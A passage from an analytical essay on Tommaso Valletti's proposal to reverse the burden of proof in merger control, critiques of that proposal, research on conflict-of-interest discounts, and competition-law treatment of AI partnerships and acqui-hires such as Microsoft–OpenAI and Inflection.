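The Commission cleared Google's purchase of Fitbit in December 2020. Among other things, Google promised not to use Europeans' Fitbit health data for advertising for ten years.

Under Valletti's rule, Google would have been on the list before it made an offer. It would have had to prove that it couldn't develop a similar device itself, that no contract with Fitbit would have served the same purpose, and that consumers would benefit. Valletti points out that Fitbit could also have remained independent, or found a buyer without Google's market power. The Commission would not have had to define a market for fitness trackers or show how the deal would harm anyone.

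He clearly expects that Google would have failed this test. It probably would have, but this isn't certain. Google had supplied software for smartwatches since 2014 without selling its own watch, and might have argued that this showed it needed Fitbit's expertise. An authority could take the same history as evidence that Google was able to enter the market. Such doubt benefits the buyer under the current rules, but would be enough to block the deal under Valletti's rule.

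### False positives and costs

Luís Cabral, an economist at New York University, thinks that reversing the burden of proof would do more harm than good. In *Mergers in High Tech* (2020), he argues that it would discourage mergers, which would reduce innovation and leave consumers worse off. He agrees that the technology giants have too much power but prefers regulation as a way to control it.

The disagreement depends on how much harmful deals hurt consumers compared with how much beneficial deals help them. Valletti's figure of 1,000 purchases in 20 years averages 50 a year. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of these are harmful and 40 beneficial, and that the presumption stops 9 of the harmful deals and 20 of the beneficial ones. Consumers then gain overall only if the average harmful deal hurts them more than 2.2 times as much as the average beneficial deal helps them. Valletti believes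 the ratio is far higher, because large firms can obtain most of the benefits without a merger and a real alternative to Google or Amazon would be worth a great deal, but nobody has measured it. Ederer and colleagues found that patent citations increased after technology purchases, which suggests that the benefits are not negligible.

Wohlleben (2025), in *The Structural Presumption*, provides some evidence on false positives by testing the 2023 US guidelines on simulated mergers. The guidelines caught more harmful mergers but also flagged many more harmless ones, and a rule based only on the change in the HHI could do better. The paper appears on the website of Bates White, an economic consultancy, but its method can be checked. The result is awkward for Lancieri and Valletti, who prefer a threshold based on the level of the HHI and would set it much lower. They reply that the level matters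 most to an authority that wants to prevent serious harm. They also intend the low threshold mainly to exempt harmless deals, while the other indicators identify the dangerous ones.

Louis Kaplow, a Harvard law professor, has a more basic objection. An authority must define a market before it can calculate concentration, and defining it properly requires the same evidence of harm that the presumption is supposed to replace. This objection is strong against the HHI threshold but weaker against a list based on sales or stock market value, which is probably the best reason to prefer Valletti's simpler 2021 proposal.

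The effect on authorities' workload is also uncertain. The Commission now examines about 30 deals a year in depth. If it had to judge all 50 purchases by the five companies, as well as those by large firms in other industries, its workload would increase considerably. Valletti expects it to fall instead, because companies would stop proposing deals they couldn't justify.

Canada has adopted a milder version. The International Center for Law & Economics (2024), a US think tank, argued in a comment on the bill that presumptions based on concentration were unlikely to provide sound guidance, but Parliament passed the reform. According to the OECD, Canadian law now presumes harm if the firms' combined share exceeds 30%, or if the HHI rises by at least 100 points to above 1,800. Unlike Valletti's list, these tests still require a market definition.

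### The EU's draft merger guidelines

The Commission published draft merger guidelines on 30 April 2026. They are to replace the 2004 guidelines on mergers between competitors and the 2008 guidelines on other mergers, according to Slaughter and May's *New EC merger guidelines*. The text was still a draft when the consultation closed on 26 June.

Cleary Gottlieb's *New Draft EC Merger Guidelines* (2026) lists five aims of the European Commission's draft. Valletti would welcome one of them, tighter rules for acquisitions by dominant companies. Others include recognising the benefits of scale and giving more weight to efficiencies. The law firm Ashurst describes a "theory of benefit" that companies could use to support a merger, and an "innovation shield" that would protect some deals involving small innovative companies. Depending on who could use it, the shield might protect some of the start-up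 purchases that concern Valletti most.

The draft guidelines do not reverse the burden of proof in the way Valletti wants. Reed Smith's *Competitiveness, resilience and sustainability at forefront of EU's draft merger guidelines* explains that the underlying legal test is unchanged. Lancieri and Valletti anticipated this limit in 2024, arguing that guidelines help but that only a change in the law would free authorities from having to prove harm in each case.

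### Corporate money and economic expertise

Valletti counts corporate influence over economists among the causes of weak enforcement. In *Doubt is Their Product* (2020), he argues that companies don't need to win an academic debate. If one paper finds harm and a company can produce another that finds none, an official with a few months to decide may conclude that the question is open. The title comes from a tobacco company memo that described doubt as the company's product. The journal *Public Money and Management* accepted a later version of *Doubt is Their Product* in August 2024.

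In the 2020 article he criticises the International Center for Law & Economics and George Mason University's Global Antitrust Institute (GAI). He calls their funding opaque and says they produce polished pamphlets instead of serious research. He cites a New York Times report that GAI, which runs courses for judges and regulators, received money from Google, Amazon and Qualcomm. In 2021 he told The Counterbalance that such centres "basically brainwash generations of judges".

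This is too sweeping. In *Technology Mergers and Corporate Control*, a 2021 article in the *Missouri Law Review*, Geoffrey Manne, founder of the International Center for Law & Economics, and his colleagues Samuel Bowman and Dirk Auer criticised proposals to shift the burden of proof. Students edit most American law reviews, so Valletti might not count the article as peer-reviewed research, but its detailed argument deserves an answer. The centre's work on presumptions addresses his policy, not his complaint about funding. On the influence of GAI's courses, Valletti cites research by Elliott Ash, Daniel Chen and Suresh Naidu, who found that economics training affected American judges' decisions, but they studied an earlier programme, not GAI's.

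Valletti also alleges that companies in the agrochemical mergers paid academics to find flaws in the Commission's innovation theory. He offers no documents to support this. Economists could make the same criticisms without being paid, and the allegation is not evidence against any particular critic.

### How far readers discount conflicted research

Valletti later helped to measure how conflicts of interest affect trust. He and the Chicago economist Luigi Zingales worked with Barrios, Lancieri and others on *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (2025), which surveyed economists and the American public. The team contacted 3,051 leading economists, of whom 18% responded, and 12,336 other academic economists, of whom 8% responded. They also surveyed a representative sample of 1,500 American adults.

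Each person read nine short descriptions of research findings in random order and rated how much they believed each one. They then learned of a possible conflict of interest, such as a consulting fee, and said how it changed their trust. The researchers converted the answers into percentages, counting "somewhat" less trust as a 20% fall and "seriously" less as a 50% fall.

On average, trust fell by 28%. For economics papers alone it fell by 34% among the public, 29% among ordinary economists and 25% among leading ones. A consulting fee of $10,000 reduced trust by 37% and one of $1 million by 44%, so the size of a payment mattered less than whether there was one. The largest fall, 52%, came when a company supplied the data and kept the right to review the results.

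Readers may already suspect a conflict before they learn of one, so the fall in trust understates how much less they value a conflicted paper. If r is the fall in trust and λ is the share of papers that readers expect to be conflicted, the discount is

r / (1 − λ(1 − r))

Barrios and colleagues found potential conflicts in 39% of papers in the *American Economic Review*. With r at 28% and λ at 39%, the formula gives a discount of about 39%, which matches their average. In the October 2024 version of their paper, they put the discount at more than half. The fall in trust was almost the same, but they classed 59% of papers as conflicted, so the estimated discount depends heavily on what counts as a conflict.

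The experiment measures trust, not actual bias. The economists who replied may have cared more about conflicts of interest than those who didn't, and everyone knew what the survey was about. Asking people to reconsider an answer after a disclosure may also suggest that they should change it. A January 2026 update to the study's registration, *Norms and Practices in the Disclosure of Conflicts of Interest* (2023), addresses this last problem with a planned new experiment in which each of 20,878 people sees a single description, either with or without the conflict.

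Barrios and colleagues found that when a paper's author had worked as an expert witness in a merger case, economists who specialise in competition and industry lost less trust in the paper than financial economists did. The pattern reversed when the author was a financial consultant. They conclude that researchers recognise bias more readily in other fields than in their own.

### Valletti's own disclosures

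Valletti does fairly well by his own standard. He stated in 2020 and again in 2023 that he had done no private consulting since leaving the Commission. Barrios and colleagues disclose Valletti's research fellowship from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity, and a grant to Lancieri from CERRE, a think tank in Brussels. Valletti even disclosed a lunch he had accepted from GAI in 2019.

The experiment also covers non-financial conflicts. Valletti, a former official, argues for giving officials stronger powers and defends an innovation theory he helped develop. Barrios and colleagues estimate a discount of 13% for authors with a record of similar findings, the smallest for any conflict they studied.

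His article with Caffarra and Crawford is a harder test. Caffarra worked at Charles River Associates, which had advised on several of the deals they discuss and was one of three consultancies Valletti later named when he criticised the profession. In the experiment, a consulting fee from a company with a direct interest in the result reduced trust by 40% on average. What Caffarra's clients stood to gain from the article is less clear, so that figure may be too high for her. Valletti was evidently willing to endorse her arguments despite her clients, and critics with corporate funding can reasonably ask him to judge their arguments the same way.

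## AI partnerships, staff hires and foundation models

Valletti has said much less about AI than about earlier technology deals, and most of his AI remarks are warnings about delay. His former co-author Caffarra has written about particular AI deals in more detail.

### What Valletti has said about AI

Valletti introduced a webinar on generative AI and market power on 12 July 2023. According to the transcript, CEPR's *GEN AI & Market Power* (2023), he recalled people saying of internet platforms 20 years earlier, "It's too early to assess. Let's wait." He said market power had followed and authorities should not repeat the mistake. He wanted the discussion of Type 1 and Type 2 errors "tilted in a certain direction". He didn't name the direction, but presumably meant that authorities should worry more about allowing harmful deals.

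At the same event, Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, argued for waiting before intervening. He said that OpenAI was a new entrant and that the large companies were investing in AI, not slowing it down. Gans was almost certain that some company formed around 2023 would be a monopolist 20 years later. But he didn't think anyone could predict which, so early intervention might aim at the wrong problem or even protect the incumbents. Valletti replied that he was "very worried" by a model of innovation that goes from monopoly to monopoly.

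Susan Athey, then chief economist of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, gave a more specific reason to act early, one that applies even if nobody can predict the next monopolist. Market leadership can change in the short period when a technology shifts, and established companies use that period to buy young rivals or lock customers into long contracts. An authority that misses the chance to act may not get another for years.

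In ProMarket's *The Trends and Cases That Will Define European Antitrust in 2025* (January 2025), Valletti welcomed the return of industrial policy but warned against giving public money and data to the largest technology companies for AI. He wrote that this "would strangle home-grown innovation and startups" in the EU and the UK and make both dependent on foreign companies for decades.

Valletti did not on either occasion discuss Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI or its hiring of staff from the start-up Inflection, so what his proposals would mean for those deals has to be inferred from his earlier work.

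The sharpest criticism of such deals comes from Caffarra, in *Aggressively Weaponizing Scaled Assets to Lock In Absolute Advantage*, a chapter she wrote alone for a report by the AI Now Institute, a US research group. She accuses technology companies of "clever lawyering", by which she means designing deals so that merger law does not apply. She cites her 2020 article with Crawford and Valletti only on the importance of acquisitions in technology, not to support her argument about AI.

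### When a partnership counts as a merger

A large company can pay an AI developer billions of dollars, supply all its computing power and sell its products without buying the developer. Whether merger law applies to such a deal depends on the country. For EU merger law to apply, the European Commission must find "a change of control on a lasting basis", a spokesperson told Fortune (2024).

UK law recognises three levels of control. A company with material influence can affect another firm's commercial policy, and a company with de facto control can determine it. Full legal control normally means holding most of the votes. Moving to a higher level can count as a new merger. The target must also have enough UK turnover, or the two firms together must supply at least 25% of some product or service.

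The CMA applied these size tests to Amazon's investment in the AI developer Anthropic. In September 2024 it found that Anthropic's UK turnover did not exceed £70 million and that the two companies' combined share of supply did not reach 25%. It therefore did not have to decide whether Amazon had influence over Anthropic. Caffarra complains that the CMA simply gave up, but it had no legal power to continue.

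US law is broader in that it covers purchases of assets as well as shares. Oxford Law Blogs (2024) describes a case in which an exclusive licence to distribute a television series, with a 27.5% commission, counted as an acquisition of assets. An exclusive licence to an AI model might count as one too, by the same reasoning.

Stanford Law School's *AI Partnerships Beyond Control* (2025) questions whether companies enter these partnerships to gain control. Large technology companies provided two-thirds of the money that AI start-ups raised in 2023. A start-up that depends on such an investor for money and computing power may avoid challenging it, even if the investor has no vote on the start-up's decisions.

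### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, an undisclosed amount in 2021, $10 billion in January 2023 and a further sum in October 2024. By then the total exceeded $13 billion, according to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025). Microsoft had no right to appoint a director under the 2023 agreements. Its influence came mainly from contracts, which the two companies have since loosened.

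| Subject | Agreement of January 2023 | Changes of October 2025 | Changes of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | OpenAI had to use Microsoft's cloud service, Azure | OpenAI could buy elsewhere without first offering Microsoft the business, but promised to buy $250 billion of Azure services | Microsoft remained the main cloud partner |
| Sale of OpenAI's models to software developers | Only through Azure | Still only through Azure | Through any cloud provider |
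| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology | Exclusive, apart from OpenAI's own rights, and without artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly AI that matches people at most work | Extended to 2032, including models made after AGI | No longer exclusive |
| Revenue | Each company shared some revenue with the other | OpenAI's payments to continue until an expert panel confirmed AGI | Microsoft stopped paying; OpenAI to pay until 2030, up to a cap |

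In January 2025 Microsoft replaced its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing power with a right of first refusal. In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business, and Microsoft received a stake of about 27%.

Germany's competition authority examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI first. It found in 2023 that Microsoft had gained "material competitive influence" but that OpenAI did too little business in Germany for a merger review, according to Fortune's *Microsoft says not OpenAI shareholder amid UK antitrust probe* (2023). Fortune adds that the partnership would raise competition problems if Microsoft cut back its own AI research. Reverse killer acquisitions raise the same concern.

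Events at OpenAI in November 2023 drew in other authorities. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, without telling Microsoft in advance. Microsoft announced that it had hired him and would take any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow. Most of the staff threatened to do so, and within days Altman was back and OpenAI had replaced most of the board. ARTICLE 19's *EU submission to European Commission on Microsoft OpenAI partnership* argued that these events strongly suggested Microsoft had decisive influence over OpenAI.

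The Commission disagreed. Vestager said in June 2024 that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control, but "the story is not over", according to OODA Loop's *Brussels explores antitrust probe into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI* (2024). She sent new questions about whether the exclusive terms harmed competitors, which the Commission can investigate under antitrust law without finding a merger.

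The CMA spent 15 months on the case. It was concerned that Microsoft could restrict rivals' access to OpenAI's models, which might weaken other cloud providers and makers of office software. OpenAI was also a potentially important customer for providers of AI computing. OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had no material influence over it. But in September 2024 it described Microsoft's position in relation to five critical inputs and gave examples of how Microsoft had used its leverage. The CMA removed most of the details before publication.

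In March 2025 the CMA concluded that Microsoft had a high level of material influence over OpenAI but not de facto control. It gave particular weight to recent changes that had made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft's computers. The CMA therefore had no new merger to review and didn't have to decide whether the partnership harmed competition.

Microsoft acknowledged that it had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019. The CMA did not consider the partnership worth investigating then, because the AI sector was at an early stage and OpenAI sold nothing in the UK. In February 2023, Microsoft told the CMA about the $10 billion investment, and the CMA again declined to investigate, this time because the influence probably dated from 2019. The law normally gives the CMA four months to act after a merger becomes known, so it was too late to review the original investment. Valletti's warning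 about "too early to assess" fits this sequence very well, and better than Caffarra's explanation does, because Microsoft could rely on the time limit only after the CMA had let the deadline pass.

A review in 2019 might still have achieved little. OpenAI had no commercial products, and under the ordinary rules the CMA would have struggled to show a likely loss of competition. If the law had treated the partnership as an acquisition, Valletti's presumption would have required Microsoft to show that it could not get the same benefits alone or through a less restrictive contract. Microsoft could have argued that few other companies would have given OpenAI so much money and computing power, but exclusivity would have been harder to justify. The partnership has since continued without most of the exclusive terms, although by 2026 OpenAI was far stronger and could attract other investors.

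### Inflection and other staff hires

In older acqui-hires, a company bought a start-up mainly for its staff. Haekens (2026), in *Reverse Acquihires in AI*, quotes Mark Zuckerberg saying that Facebook bought companies "to get excellent people". In newer acqui-hires, a large company hires the start-up's people and licenses its technology, while the start-up remains a separate firm.

In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff, including its co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and took a non-exclusive licence to its technology. Inflection developed foundation models and a chatbot called Pi, and had raised $1.3 billion a few months earlier. According to Caffarra, Microsoft paid $650 million.

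The CMA could treat this as a merger because UK merger law covers "enterprises", and an enterprise can be just part of a business's activities. Ordinary recruitment doesn't transfer an enterprise, but this team had worked together, brought its know-how and could keep using the technology under licence, so it could continue much of Inflection's work. The CMA decided that Microsoft had acquired at least part of Inflection's activities.

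The CMA nevertheless cleared the deal in September 2024. Pi had few users compared with the leading chatbots, and the CMA didn't regard Inflection as a strong competitor in foundation models. Caffarra objects that in a new industry, control of computing power, data and talent matters more than current market shares. Her general point is sound, but the price supports the CMA's judgement here. Microsoft paid half of what Inflection had recently raised, which suggests that Inflection was unlikely to overtake its rivals soon.

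The Commission also regarded the deal as a merger, but could not review it directly because Inflection's sales were too low. Seven EU countries had asked it to review the deal under Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation, which lets national authorities refer deals to Brussels. On 3 September 2024 the Court of Justice ruled in a case about the biotechnology companies Illumina and Grail that countries could not refer deals they had no power to review themselves. The seven withdrew their requests, and the Commission closed the file. In November Germany's authority also found that the hiring counted as a merger, but it could not review it because Inflection had no substantial business in Germany.

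All three authorities thus treated hiring a team and taking a licence as a merger. Thresholds were the obstacle in the EU and Germany. Valletti's listing of large buyers would remove them if it applied to every purchase those buyers made.

Other large companies soon made similar deals. In 2024 Amazon hired senior staff from Adept, and Google did the same with Character.AI. In June 2025 Meta invested more than $14 billion in Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers, for a 49% stake without voting rights. It also hired Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, and some of his colleagues. A commentary on BeBeez calls hiring a start-up's best people a smart form of "regulatory arbitrage". Scale AI also worked for Google and OpenAI, which reduced or ended their business with it after the deal. The deal could therefore harm rivals' supply of data, even though Scale AI didn't compete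 with Meta in building models.

Regulators have been slow to settle on a response. Vestager promised in June 2024 that hiring deals would not "slip through our merger control rules" if they amounted to mergers (Fortune, *EU to grill Microsoft rivals about OpenAI investment*, 2024). She also said that they did not yet require a "systematic" response (Hemmadi, *Big Tech's AI 'acqui-hire' deals aren't a worrying trend*). A year later Olivier Guersent, the departing head of DG COMP, suggested in an interview that scrutiny might come soon (Foo, *Big Tech's acquihire deals face regulatory scrutiny, outgoing EU antitrust official says*, 2025). The US Federal Trade Commission has since signalled that it will treat these deals more like mergers, according to the University of Bern's *Prof. Igor Letina on Acquihires in AI*.

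Benkert, Letina and Liu (2023) show how hiring a start-up's team can do harm even when the start-up doesn't compete with the buyer. In their model, two rival companies can each take over a start-up from an unrelated market. To use invented figures, suppose that the team costs 10 to hire and is worth 8 to either company, so neither would normally want it. If a company also loses 5 when its rival gets the team, then a company that expects its rival to hire would rather hire first and lose 2 than wait and lose 5. The team may be less useful there than it was at the start-up, and a review limited to lost competition between the buyer and the start-up would not detect this harm.

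This is possible in theory, but nobody knows how often it happens. *Acquihires and Other Antitrust Ghost Stories*, by the International Center for Law & Economics, argues that acqui-hires are not new and that the evidence on them is unsettled. It compares the current alarm over acqui-hires with the earlier alarm over killer acquisitions, for which good evidence came mainly from pharmaceuticals.

### Did the investors stop building their own models?

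Google invested in Anthropic while developing Gemini, now one of the leading families of models. This makes Google the clearest counterexample to the idea that AI partnerships work like reverse killer acquisitions, in which the investor gives up models it would otherwise have built.

Amazon also invested in Anthropic while continuing to build its own models. In December 2024 it announced the Nova family of models, which it promoted as low-priced. Amazon now offers customers a cheaper alternative to the models of Anthropic, which it partly owns.

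The case is stronger against Microsoft. The CMA notes that Microsoft developed the Turing family of models and smaller ones such as Florence and Phi. Microsoft's first large Turing language model, announced in February 2020, was the largest that anyone had publicly described. In 2021 Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia built one with 530 billion parameters, three times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. Microsoft evidently had engineers who could train very large models, but in the following years it relied on OpenAI for its most important AI products, and the best-known models of its own were small.

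A contract may explain part of this. The October 2025 agreement allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI independently, and Suleyman, by then head of Microsoft's consumer AI division, said that the earlier terms had prevented this. He announced a new team to work on "superintelligence" within days of the agreement. The timing is only weak evidence that the partnership had been holding Microsoft back, because Microsoft had already released a large in-house model for testing that August and every major AI company was increasing its spending at the time.

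There is also evidence that Microsoft could not have caught up alone. In June 2019 its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote to colleagues that he was very worried about Google's lead and that Microsoft was years behind in large-scale machine learning. The email, which became public in the US antitrust case against Google, helps to explain why Microsoft invested in OpenAI, but a company that worried might instead have spent the money on its own laboratory.

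Better evidence would come from inside the companies. Documents might show that managers compared a partnership with an in-house model and cancelled the model after signing. Records of computing power would also help, since a company can keep a research team but deny it the chips to train a competitive model. An authority should also ask for any clause that limits the size or purpose of the investor's own models, because such a clause would be easier to judge than a prediction about what the investor might have built.

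The Inflection deal had almost the opposite effect on Microsoft. Suleyman's team strengthened Microsoft's ability to build models without OpenAI, but the industry lost Inflection as an independent developer. A regulator that looked only for abandoned projects at the buyer would have missed that loss, because Microsoft had started a new project.

### Merger review, computing power and the DMA

Merger review can stop a large company from absorbing a developer, but it doesn't help a developer that can't get computing power. In CEPR's webinar, Andreas Mundt, president of Germany's competition authority, argued that AI would mostly strengthen established companies because they already had cloud infrastructure, data and money. The CMA later provisionally found that Microsoft, Amazon and Google had strong positions in the computing services used for AI.

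Authorities can challenge exclusive supply contracts under ordinary antitrust law. They could also require a dominant cloud provider to serve rival developers on fair terms, or to share certain data. Such rules must set a price low enough to make access worthwhile, but high enough that companies still have good reason to build data centres.

Caffarra wants a new theory of harm, the "weaponization of scaled complements". Under it, an authority could object when a large company combines its chips, data and money to occupy a new field before others can. The advantage is real, but the description also fits ordinary investment by a large company, and she doesn't explain how an authority would distinguish weaponization from that.

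The DMA offers a different route because its duties apply without a finding of abuse. Its list of services includes search engines, operating systems, virtual assistants and cloud computing, but not foundation models as such. Some duties still help AI developers. For example, Google must let rivals use certain Android features on the same terms as its own services, which matters to companies whose assistants need to respond to voice commands or work inside other apps.

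*Foundation Models and Generative AI Applications* (2025) argues that this is where regulation is most needed. It argues that the risk of lock-in is greatest in the products people use, especially on phones, and smaller in chips and data. But according to ICLE, the Commission has acknowledged that the DMA can't solve all the competition problems in AI. ICLE thinks AI agents require a rethink of the whole law.

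Valletti has given only general support to these tools. His merger presumption would apply to large companies in any industry. In a ProMarket article, he wrote that private lawsuits and rules set in advance for Big Tech "may help keep competition policy on life support", which is faint praise for laws like the DMA. His most specific position on AI is about subsidies and data. He had low expectations of European merger control, noting that the EU blocked so few mergers that blocking none would make little difference.

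### Rivalry among models

The argument for restraint has become stronger in one respect since 2023. At the webinar, the economist Daron Acemoglu feared a duopoly of Google and the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership. Anthropic has since joined the leaders, and Amazon, Meta, Mistral and several Chinese companies also develop large models. *Competition in Generative AI*, from the European think tank cep, concludes that foundation model development has become more competitive. It warns instead about AI agents and about chatbots that become hard to leave because they remember so much about their users.

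Open-weight models, such as the Kimi family from the Chinese company Moonshot, limit what the leading developers can charge because anyone can download and run them. The best open-weight models are some months behind the leading closed ones. That lag is short compared with the years Google has led in search, and it matters less to customers who need a good, cheap model than to those who need the best.

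The number of models is a poor measure of competition. The Centre for European Reform cited an early CMA count of 330 foundation models, but many had few users. According to *The AI Boom Is Following a Familiar Script*, by the competition consultancy Fideres, the combined usage share of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini rose from about 85% in 2025 to 91% in 2026. Even if the three split that 91% equally, the HHI would be about 2,760, far above the 1,800 threshold in the US guidelines. The usage data are weak, though, and the ranking differs between markets. Fideres also reports that Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI among business customers.

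Today's strong rivalry may also be temporary. Korinek and his co-author Jai Vipra found fierce competition in 2024 but expected economies of scale to push the industry towards concentration, because training a model is a large fixed cost. If training costs $1 billion, a developer with 10 million customers must recover $100 from each, while one with 100 million needs only $10. The larger developer can charge less or spend more on its next model. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns of a more immediate risk in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026), which is that dominant companies could absorb weakened rivals if investment collapses.

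Critics of early action, such as ICLE, reply that large technology companies are themselves important competitors in AI, and that threatening them whenever they form a partnership or launch a product would reduce competition. Anthropic's rise gives this argument some support, because it depended on money and computing power from Amazon and Google. The article *How does competition policy need to change in a world of AI* considers the traditional tools of competition policy largely adequate, although authorities may find it harder to prove bad intent when algorithms make the decisions.

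Whether an authority should wait or act depends on the action it is considering. Blocking Amazon's investment in Anthropic in 2023 might have deprived customers of one of today's leading developers. Forbidding an exclusive cloud contract, or a clause that stops an investor from building its own models, would have carried much less risk. An authority could also watch for signs that rivalry is weakening. Aoki (2026), in *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets*, proposes indicators that include entry, innovation, customers' ability to switch, changes in market position and access to essential inputs. She would change the weight of each over time, which suits an industry where new models appear every few months but data centres take years to build.
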